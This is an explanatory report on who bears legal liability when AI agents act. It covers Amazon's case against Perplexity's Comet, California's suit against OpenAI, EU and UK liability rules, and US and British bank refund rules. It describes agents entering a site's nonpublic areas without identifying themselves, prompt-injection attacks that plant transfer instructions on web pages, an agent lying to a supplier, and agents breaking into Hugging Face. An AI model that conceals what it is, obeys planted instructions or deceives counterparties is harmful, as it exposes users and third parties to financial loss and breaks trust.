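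Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay within the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Perplexity's assistant entered nonpublic parts without identifying itself, so Amazon couldn't tell it from a human shopper. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, demanded that Perplexity stop (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025), and Amazon sued in November.

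Amazon sued Perplexity under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity argued that the login data belonged to its users and never reached its servers, according to MLex's *Perplexity AI says it never obtained Amazon's data* (2025).

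On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon customers' accounts while Amazon's lawsuit against it continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Her decision had support in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website can revoke an outside company's access even if users have shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied this rule to AI agents.

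The appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. On the evidence so far, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably had not. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had sent messages through Facebook.

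*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person". The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals. The law applies in both criminal and civil cases, and courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The ruling may protect only some agents. A dot works on a cloud computer that OpenAI supplies, so if it opens a shop's website from there, the user's computer may not be involved. The court left open whether a company could be liable if its servers communicated directly with the website or if it had more control over the agent. OpenAI therefore has less reason than Perplexity to rely on the decision, although a customer might see no difference between the two agents making the same purchase.

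Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling was a forecast of who would probably win on the evidence then available, so better evidence about how Comet communicates could still change the result.

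Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, Meta's agent. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September without waiting for a judgment. Amazon's message to shoppers cited the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. The appeals court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether websites might now bring claims against users. He sees good arguments on both sides: people can't research the terms of every site they visit, but a site that has clearly refused agents has some reason to expect the law's support. Shops seem far more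 likely to close customers' accounts than to sue them, since suing would be expensive.

The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including for negligence, so the decision doesn't settle who pays if Comet buys 40 toasters instead of four. A court could treat the assistant as the user's tool under a hacking law and still hold its maker responsible if the tool is badly made.

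### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit brings the foreseeability question from the earlier cases before a court, and OpenAI's own timeline will likely be evidence.

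OpenAI could argue that its leaders did not expect an attack. California would likely answer that some employees had already seen the agents' message board, and that a careful company would have passed the warning on.

Assembly Bill 316's ban on blaming the AI may not apply to all of the state's claims if the court reads the law strictly. The law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, not the state's. Even without the ban, an argument that the agents acted alone would be weak, because the state's complaint is about the safeguards OpenAI chose. The case is new, and its arguments are untested.

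### The EU's AI Act: duties, but no right to compensation

The AI Act is mainly a set of safety rules that regulators enforce. A person who loses money can complain to an authority, but the Act itself doesn't entitle that person to compensation.

Its main roles are "provider" and "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The term covers both the company that trained the model and the integrator that built a product on it, though their duties differ. A deployer, such as an operator, uses a system in its work. Somebody who uses an agent for private purposes is not a deployer.

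Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give integrators enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

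The Act's strictest duties for complete systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

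An agent that pays a furniture maker's invoices would not usually be high-risk, because paying bills isn't on the list. Deciding who receives public benefits is on it, so a European version of Michigan's system would probably have to meet the stricter rules. The list focuses on risks to people's rights and safety, and a tool that only moves money can fall outside most of it, even if it can empty an account.

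If a provider ignored a safety measure required by the Act, a national court might still treat the breach as evidence of fault. The claimant would rely on that country's negligence law, which the Act leaves largely unchanged.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have covered fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* notes that it would have applied whatever the system's level of risk. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company's fault was proven, courts could in some cases also have presumed that the fault caused the system's output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the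 proposal because it expected no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of business.

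A claimant under the directive must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. An agent that was on sale before the date may remain under the older rules unless its maker changes it substantially. This could matter for dots and Muse, which both appeared before then and may receive many updates.

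Two provisions address the problem of evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose them, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

The second provision helps claimants when the technology is complex. If a claimant can show that an agent was probably defective but would find it excessively difficult to prove exactly how, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, and the company then has to rebut the presumption. A private customer would no longer need to pay experts to rerun an agent hundreds of times to have any chance of winning.

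A maker can usually avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence. It generally can't argue that a fault appeared only after the sale if the fault came from an update under its control. A third party's part in the damage doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the victim. That rule would help victims of prompt injection, where a criminal exploits a weakness that the maker left in the product.

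These advantages apply only to certain losses, however, and only people can claim, not companies:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Sends €3,000 of a person's savings to a stranger | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a person's family photographs | Yes, if the person suffers a material loss, such as the cost of recovering them |
| Deletes a car rental company's bookings | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are for business |
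| Leaks a person's medical records | Not by itself, though EU data protection law may give compensation |
| Causes psychological harm that a doctor recognises | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| Switches off the heating, so that a home's pipes burst | Yes, because the claimant's property is damaged |

The first row describes the main danger of giving an agent access to a bank account. The EU has therefore made it easier to prove claims about defective software, but those claims do not cover the loss a payment agent is most likely to cause. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped more, because it would have eased proof in ordinary fault claims, which can cover financial loss where national law allows it.

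British product liability law is even narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce thinks the Act generally applies only when AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats software. Extending the Act to software would not help someone who lost savings unless the reform also covered that kind of loss.

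### Why lost money is so hard to recover

Money in a bank account is legally a debt that the bank owes its customer. When an agent sends that money to a stranger, nobody is injured and no property is damaged, so lawyers call the result pure economic loss. Courts more readily award financial losses that follow from an injury or property damage.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut an electricity cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for damage to the metal in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover £1,767 in lost profit on four further batches that it had no power to melt. The same careless act caused all three losses, but the factory could not recover the last because it did not result from damage to the factory's property.

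California has a similar rule. After a huge leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court decided that the businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income when the leak had caused them no injury or property damage.

The usual justification is that financial losses have no natural limit on how far they spread. If the furniture maker's agent fails to pay a timber supplier, the supplier may pay its driver late, and the driver may miss a rent payment. A small mistake could make the furniture maker liable to dozens of people it has never met. Courts also expect businesses to protect themselves through contracts and insurance.

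This reasoning applies better to the driver's landlord than to the owner of the emptied account. When an agent sends $40,000 to the wrong place, the amount is certain and the account has one owner, so liability would not expand endlessly. A court could allow the owner's claim and still refuse claims from people further down the chain of losses, but the general rule doesn't automatically distinguish between them.

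In England, the main exception requires a special relationship in which one party took on responsibility for the other. Claims for economic harm from AI will generally involve either professional negligence or false statements, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, an article on the Taskforce's draft.

The first of these would cover a financial adviser who lets an agent mishandle a client's savings, because the adviser accepted responsibility for the money and using software doesn't remove that responsibility. An integrator that sells a business an agent specifically to manage its payments may have accepted a similar responsibility. But claimants like these usually have a contract, which may limit what they can recover. The rule is hardest on people with no contract, for example when a stranger's agent drains their account.

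A company may also be liable for false statements its chatbot makes. If the company presents the chatbot as communicating on its behalf, a court will probably treat the chatbot's statements as the company's own. Someone who loses money by relying on a careless false statement may then have a claim. Slaughter and May report that the Taskforce would judge carelessness by how the company designed, tested or deployed the system. Such a claim is harder to make if the company clearly warned that the output comes from AI and that nobody has checked it.

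Deceit is harder to prove. If an agent lies to a supplier and no employee told it to, the supplier has to show that a person was sufficiently involved in the lie. The Taskforce would require that a person knew enough about what the system would communicate and intended others to act on it, or was reckless about whether it was true. A manager who had read complaints about the agent's lies and left it running might meet that test. A manager who had never checked would more likely face a negligence claim.

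Other European countries have different rules on purely financial loss. French law has no general bar on claims for it, while the main negligence provision of German law protects a person's body, property and certain other rights, but not wealth as such. The same mistaken payment could therefore support a claim in France and fail to support one in Germany. Separate payment laws may require a bank to refund the customer without a finding of negligence.

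### The position of each party

The table summarises who can be liable in each place. It leaves aside deliberate crimes and bank refunds.

| Party | England and Wales | California and US federal law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contract; negligence, but unlikely for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of a general model | Negligence; cannot plead in California that the AI acted autonomously | AI Act duties for general models; strict liability for a defective model in a product, for covered losses |
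| Integrator | Contract; negligence, especially for a tool with one purpose | As for a developer; anti-hacking claims possible if its own servers enter a site that refuses it | AI Act duties as provider; strict liability for a defective product, for covered losses |
| Operator | Contract; its own carelessness and its employees'; some duties it cannot delegate | Contract; negligence; cannot plead in California that the AI acted autonomously | AI Act duties as deployer, mostly for high-risk uses; national contract and negligence law |
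| Private user | Careless use; lower damages if partly at fault | Careless use; may be the person who "accessed" a website, and remains bound by its terms | No deployer duties for private use; national contract and negligence law |
| Injured third party: what can it recover? | Injury and property damage; purely financial loss only in exceptional cases | Broadly the same in negligence, with variations between states | Strict liability for people's injuries, private property and private data; financial loss depends on national law |

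## Who bears the loss when an AI agent moves a customer's money?

A customer whose AI agent sends money to the wrong place can ask the bank for a refund before suing anyone. In the United States and Britain, a bank must usually refund most or all of an unauthorised transfer from a personal account, even if the bank was careful. If the law treats the transfer as authorised, the customer normally loses the full amount, unless the recipient returns it or a company behind the agent has to pay compensation. Lawmakers wrote these rules with thieves and relatives in mind, so it is often unclear how they apply to an agent. In late 2026 some large American banks tried to settle the question with terms that treat whatever a customer's agent does as authorised.

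### What counts as an unauthorised transfer

The American rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers most electronic payments from personal accounts, including debit card purchases and transfers through an app, but generally not wire transfers.

Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the customer initiated it without "actual authority" and the customer got no benefit from it. If an agent mistakenly pays a customer's rent three months early, she has benefited, so the payment does not count as unauthorised.

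The main exception is that if a customer gives someone an "access device", that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that they are no longer allowed. An access device is a card, code or other way into the account that the customer can use to make transfers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) includes a username and password in its definition.

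The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a customer lends her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, she is liable for the full $500. But a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or code from her through fraud or robbery.

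Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify. If an AI agent moved the money, the customer therefore has to attribute the transfer to a human or a company, such as a thief or the agent's supplier. The same definition means the agent can't be a person to whom she gave access, but that doesn't help her if no person initiated the transfer.

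### The $50 and $500 limits

When a thief uses a lost or stolen login, the customer's share of the stolen money depends on how quickly she tells the bank. eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits her share to $50 if she reports within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, and to $500 if she reports later. The $500 can include up to $50 of what the thief took during those two days, plus any amount taken between then and her report that the bank proves she would have prevented by reporting within the two days.

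Suppose she learns on Monday that a thief has her login, and the thief makes a single transfer of $3,000. Her two business days end at midnight on Wednesday.

| When the thief takes $3,000 | Her loss if she reports on Wednesday | Her loss if she reports on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | $50 | $50 |
| Thursday | $0, because she had already warned the bank | $500 |

Reporting late therefore doesn't increase her share of the money already taken, but later thefts are a greater risk. If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, her liability is unlimited for transfers after that period that a timely report would have prevented. If the thief took another $3,000 on the seventieth day, she could lose the full amount.

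The customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of writing a PIN on a debit card, which may be negligent but doesn't affect the refund. The refund should also be unaffected if a thief steals a password that the customer gave to a badly protected app.

The CFPB's commentary bars a bank from using a contract to make a customer pay more for an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows, though a contract can make the customer pay less. The Act also bans waivers of the rights it gives. It requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, which matters when the only record is a correct password.

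After a customer reports an error, the bank usually has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. A customer who reports more than 60 days after the statement can lose the right to this procedure, but the liability limits still apply.

### How one loss of $3,000 could be treated

Suppose a customer connects an agent to her checking account to pay her bills, and $3,000 goes to somebody she never meant to pay.

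In one version, the agent's supplier stored her bank password, and a thief stole it and made the transfer. She never gave the thief access, so the transfer should count as unauthorised and cost her at most $50 if she reports the theft in time. The exception for shared passwords covers the person she gave hers to, but not anyone who later steals it, though the bank could argue that she chose to share it.

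She might lose even less if the supplier held an access token that only its software could use. A court could decide that such a token isn't an access device, because she could not use it to make transfers herself. The $50 and $500 tiers don't apply to unauthorised transfers made without an access device, so she would then lose nothing if she reported the transfer within 60 days of the statement.

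Suppose that instead of stealing a login, a criminal plants an instruction to transfer money on a web page, and a customer's agent follows it while comparing phone contracts. The customer would argue that the criminal initiated the transfer and merely used her agent to make it. If a virus on her laptop had sent the money, few people would call the payment authorised because the laptop was hers.

The bank would compare the agent to a bookkeeper who is tricked by a con artist into paying a false bill. The bookkeeper still makes the payment using access that the customer provided, so on that view the customer bears the $3,000 loss.

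Both comparisons are reasonable. The customer did not choose the criminal the way she would choose a bookkeeper, and she could not have told the bank to stop accepting his instructions. But unlike someone whose computer catches a virus, she chose to let software both read strangers' web pages and pay people. Digital Transactions, a payments magazine, describes a similar hijacking and finds no established framework for dividing the loss among the customer, the agent and the bank.

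The last version involves no criminal. She asks the agent to "get the deposit ready for the new flat", meaning that it should move $3,000 into her savings account. Instead, it sends the money to a landlord whose flat she had already turned down. If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer, just as if she had mistyped an account number. If the supplier made it, she had given the supplier access and it exceeded its authority, like the brother with the card. She bears the loss either way, though she can ask the landlord to return the money, since people generally can't keep money paid to them by mistake.

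She has a better argument if she gave the agent her password only to read her balance. The CFPB's comment concerns a customer who hands over access and also grants authority to make transfers, and she never granted that authority. The bank could answer that the regulation refers only to handing over access. A read-only token would have avoided this dispute.

| Cause | Legal reading | Loss if she reports promptly | Loss if she reports late |
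|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Unauthorised, because the thief had no authority | Up to $50 | Up to $50 or $500, depending on when the money left |
| Stolen login | Authorised, because she shared the password (a weak argument) | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Planted instruction | Unauthorised, because the criminal initiated it | Probably $0, at most $50 | Probably the same for this transfer |
| Planted instruction | Authorised, because the agent used access she gave it | $3,000 | $3,000 |
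| Misunderstanding | Authorised, because the agent was her tool or her delegate | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Misunderstanding | Unauthorised, because she allowed the agent only to read | Probably $0, at most $50 | Probably the same for this transfer |

The customer's loss from a planted instruction is "probably $0" because the two-day deadline runs from the loss or theft of an access device, and no device was lost or stolen. A bank may still try to charge the customer $50.

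Prompt reporting helps the customer even if the first transfer was authorised. Once she has told the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, the exception doesn't apply to any it makes after that.

### Paying by credit card

If the agent had used a credit card, Regulation Z would apply instead. It limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the limit doesn't rise to $500 if she reports it late. The card networks' policies often reduce her liability to zero.

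However, the definition of unauthorised use is not clearly more generous. It excludes use by someone with "apparent authority", meaning someone the cardholder has allowed to appear to have permission. A bank could argue that an agent with her card details fits that description, so she might still bear the loss from a planted instruction or a misunderstanding.

Her position is better in practice because the money stays in her bank account while she disputes the charge. She can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if she authorised the purchase. If her agent buys a $3,000 sofa from a shop that never delivers, she may get the charge reversed. If the agent had paid by bank transfer, she would have to seek a refund from the seller. OpenAI's wallet pays by card, so its users may have these rights too, depending on the card.

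### The British rules

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone stole her card or login, but nothing if she could not have noticed the theft before the payment. She must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the money left the account.

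A stolen login would therefore usually cost her no more than £35 of a £3,000 loss. But she can lose the whole amount if she was grossly negligent in protecting the login. Gross negligence means much more than an ordinary lapse, but a British customer who gives her banking password to an unknown agent still takes a risk that an American customer does not take under Regulation E.

British law also allows licensed companies to start payments from customers' bank accounts. If an unauthorised payment goes through such a company, the bank must refund the customer and can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault. The customer doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. This would be a sensible arrangement for payment agents, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent logs in with her password.

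Separate rules cover authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives people into sending money themselves. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), where a couple had sent £700,000 abroad to fraudsters, the UK Supreme Court held that a bank normally has to carry out a customer's clear instruction, even if she was tricked into giving it. Since October 2024, however, banks have had to reimburse most victims who paid through the main domestic payment systems, up to £85,000 per claim. The customer's bank may deduct up to £100, and the bank that received the money pays half the cost. A grossly negligent customer can lose this protection unless she was vulnerable.

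A payment caused by a planted instruction is hard to classify under either set of rules. The bank might argue that the customer authorised the payment by letting the agent make payments, and that it wasn't push payment fraud because only her software was deceived. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the agent's action counts as her consent, its mistake should arguably count as her being deceived. If she won on either point, she would recover at least £2,900 of her £3,000.

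She would probably recover less after an honest misunderstanding, because the fraud scheme would not apply. If the agent entered the wrong account number, the bank would only have to make reasonable efforts to get the money back.

### October 2026: banks shut agents out

Banks reacted within weeks of the launch of Muse and dots in September 2026. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 22 October 2026) reported that banks were seeing agents carry out unauthorised activities and were rewriting their terms to ban them. "Unauthorised" may mean without the bank's permission rather than the customer's, so these reports are weak evidence of how much money customers have lost.

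The largest banks had acted by then, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). JPMorgan announced on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts, citing the risk of thousands of "rogue agents". It will not let outside agents operate in its systems until it has finished building its own protective tools.

Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account. It is also working with the agents' suppliers to make sure customers can trace money an agent has moved.

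Citi does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still give certain data-sharing companies read-only access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) adds that the broker Charles Schwab announced a similar ban the same week and was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

By late October JPMorgan had blocked outside AI that used customers' logins, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), which cites Wired. PNC, another large bank, restricted AI transfers and payments it had not authorised.

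Such a ban works only if the bank can tell an agent from the customer, which is difficult when the agent logs in with her password. Banks therefore also had a reason to decide who would pay if an agent gained access despite the ban.

### November 2026: new terms for customers

Citi (2026) added a section on AI agents to its online user agreement in November. It cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". The same applies if the login is later "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed" to other people or agents. Customers are also responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The terms do not cover Citi's own AI tools.

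Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat an AI agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", according to the full agreement quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder, saying that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank does not verify these transactions or review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated the agents through prompt injection. Customers must keep evidence that they have ended an agent's access and show it to the bank on request.

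Wells Fargo's May 2026 agreement already made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". The November version treats software similarly.

JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make whoever uses an agent responsible if it makes errors or exceeds its authority. They also require the agent to identify itself at all times, label its traffic, and answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. The Korea Daily reported that Bank of America warned customers not to give AI systems their logins. According to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), the banks are telling customers that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or a criminal hacks it.

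### Can the new terms make customers pay?

The new terms change little for losses caused by an honest misunderstanding, because Regulation E probably already leaves those losses with a customer who let the agent make payments.

Citi's clause on leaked logins goes much further. If a thief steals the login from the agent's supplier and takes $3,000, the clause would treat the theft as authorised by the customer. Regulation E depends on actual authority, and the thief had none. Because a contract can't raise the customer's share above the legal limits, the clause is unlikely to survive a challenge by a personal customer who reported the theft in time. The clause doesn't repeat the exception for "applicable law" in Citi's sentence about an agent's errors, but that shouldn't matter, because the legal limits apply whether or not the agreement mentions them.

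The terms matter most for planted instructions, where the law is unclear. A bank could present the agreement as evidence that the customer authorised everything her agent did. The customer could reply that the ban on contracting out would then be worthless, because a bank could define any theft as authorised. Her argument seems stronger, because what she permitted should depend more on what she told the agent to do and which powers she gave it than on a sentence in an agreement that few people read. But no court has tested the new clauses, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect litigation.

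A clause can also affect customers who never go to court. A customer who reads that she is responsible for everything her agent does may not ask for a refund the law guarantees. The requirement that customers keep proof they ended an agent's access could have a similar effect, even though Regulation E lets them report a problem by telephone and doesn't require them to keep evidence of the call.

Business customers have much less protection. Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's agreement excludes business accounts from the Regulation E limits, and the regulation does cover only personal accounts. Under state commercial codes, a business may have to bear the loss even from an unauthorised payment if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The business can generally shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through its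 own staff or another source it controlled. The furniture maker whose agent's login leaked might struggle to prove this. Under Citi's agreement, businesses accept responsibility when employees or outsiders use their logins without authorisation.

### Security, cheap deposits and the freedom to delegate

The banks have good security reasons for restricting agents. Criminals can still hijack some agents with planted text, and a bank that has to refund the customer may pay for a weakness in another company's product. The bank can't inspect that product or see what the customer asked for. A trick that works on many copies of the same agent could also leave the bank owing many refunds at once. Bank of America wants a person to approve outgoing money, which is similar to what official guidance recommends for agents generally.

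Banks would also lose money if agents moved customers' savings to accounts that pay more interest. According to figures Albu reports from the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, the average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an assistant could automatically move spare cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A household with $10,000 would then earn $330 to $500 a year in interest instead of $10.

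JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined annual earnings. Not every customer would use an agent and some cash has to stay available for bills, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, but even a tenth of that loss would matter to a bank's management. The economist also warned that losing cheap deposits could make it harder for banks to fund loans, which could hurt borrowers as well as shareholders.

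Both motives are probably real, and the details of a restriction can help show which matters more. Moving money to the customer's own account elsewhere carries less risk of theft than paying a stranger, but the bank loses the deposit. A bank concerned only with theft might allow such transfers through a narrow token, with a daily cap and a check on the account's owner. That check isn't perfect, because thieves sometimes open accounts in their victims' names. JPMorgan is also building its own automatic cash-moving service, called Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS. The bank can supervise its own product much more closely, but it also has a better chance of keeping the customer's money.

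Customers have long let relatives and bookkeepers handle their money, and the law leaves customers with some of the risk. An AI agent could be particularly useful to people who find banking difficult because of illness, disability or lack of time. Refusing all AI agents makes that help harder to get, and it protects banks from competition that would also benefit people with small balances.

A total ban may also make agents less safe. If a bank offers no proper connection, a determined customer may give the agent her password instead. The bank would block an agent that identifies itself but might let through one that imitates her. Read-only access avoids the main danger, but it doesn't let an agent pay bills.

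In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to make account information available to consumers, and its definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. But the Act doesn't clearly entitle a customer to have that representative make payments.

Banks can therefore reasonably refuse agents that hide what they are or use a shared password. A general ban is harder to justify, because it would also block agents that identify themselves, stay within a small limit and get the customer's approval for each new payee.

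### Regulators examine the terms

Regulators initially seemed sympathetic to the banks. In October, Albu reported that regulators had privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. Bank executives had also contacted the Federal Reserve about the growing use of agents for financial transactions, but the Fed declined to comment.

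PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was investigating whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted losses to customers. An inquiry does not establish that the banks broke the law. It is also consistent with the regulators' earlier support for keeping agents out, since a regulator can hold that view and still object to charging customers for a theft.

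The CFPB could remove much of the uncertainty by adding examples to its commentary of an AI agent that misunderstands its user and one that follows a criminal's planted instruction. Treating payments in the second case as unauthorised would give banks a reason to demand safer connections, but it would also make them pay for failures in products they did not build.

PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear responsibility for transaction accidents, The Korea Daily reported. His bank would benefit from that, but Regulation E gives his position some support. A company that doesn't hold a customer's account can take on most of a bank's duties under the regulation if it issues her an access device for the account and has no agreement with the bank about that access. An agent's supplier might qualify if it gives customers a login through which they can send money from their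 bank accounts. If so, the customer could demand her refund from the supplier. A supplier that only stores her existing bank password has a better argument that it hasn't issued an access device.

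## How should responsibility be divided among developers, integrators and operators?

Bill Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, wants AI developers to pay for transaction accidents. The law mostly leaves the division of responsibility to contracts and to judges in individual cases. A developer and an integrator can bargain over who pays and adjust their prices to match, so the choice of legal rule matters less to them than to a consumer who has to accept standard terms. It matters most to a stranger who has no contract with the developer, integrator or operator.

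### Five principles that point to different companies

Arguments about dividing responsibility usually rely on one of five principles. For an agent that misreads account numbers on invoices, they don't all lead to the same company:

| Principle | Who should pay | In the case of the misread number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Whoever could have changed what the system did | Mainly the integrator, which chose the tools and checks | Several companies usually had some control |
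| Knowledge | Whoever knew of the danger or could easily have learned of it | Whichever company saw the fault in testing | A company may avoid testing so that it doesn't find out |
| Benefit | Whoever profits from the activity | All three, since each gains from the product | A company can profit without being able to prevent the loss |
| Ability to pay | Whoever can absorb the loss or insure against it | Often the developer | Smaller companies have less reason to take care |
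| Cheapest avoidance | Whoever could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost | Depends on what each precaution costs | Somebody has to estimate those costs |

IMDA's working group favoured dividing responsibility according to a mix of control, access to information and closeness to the user, but its members disagreed about how much to expect of developers. Some would expect a developer to deal only with general risks, such as data leaks, because it can't anticipate every use of its model. Others replied that developers have the most control over how a model behaves, so they should build in strong protections and give everyone else more information about the risks.

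In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply. Suppose an AI agent misreads account numbers, costing its 1,000 business customers a total of $3 million a year. The developer could retrain the model for $4 million a year. Each customer could check its payments by hand for $2,000, or $2 million altogether. The integrator could add an automatic comparison with suppliers' records for $100,000. If each measure would prevent nearly all the losses, the integrator should be liable, because liability would give it a financial reason to add the check.

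Calabresi's rule can make different companies responsible for different kinds of harm. When a business leaves a powerful access token in a file, as PocketOS did, its staff can remove the token in minutes, while the developer would have to make its model behave well around every such file. The rule therefore works better when applied to one type of accident at a time than as a reason to give developers a fixed share of every loss.

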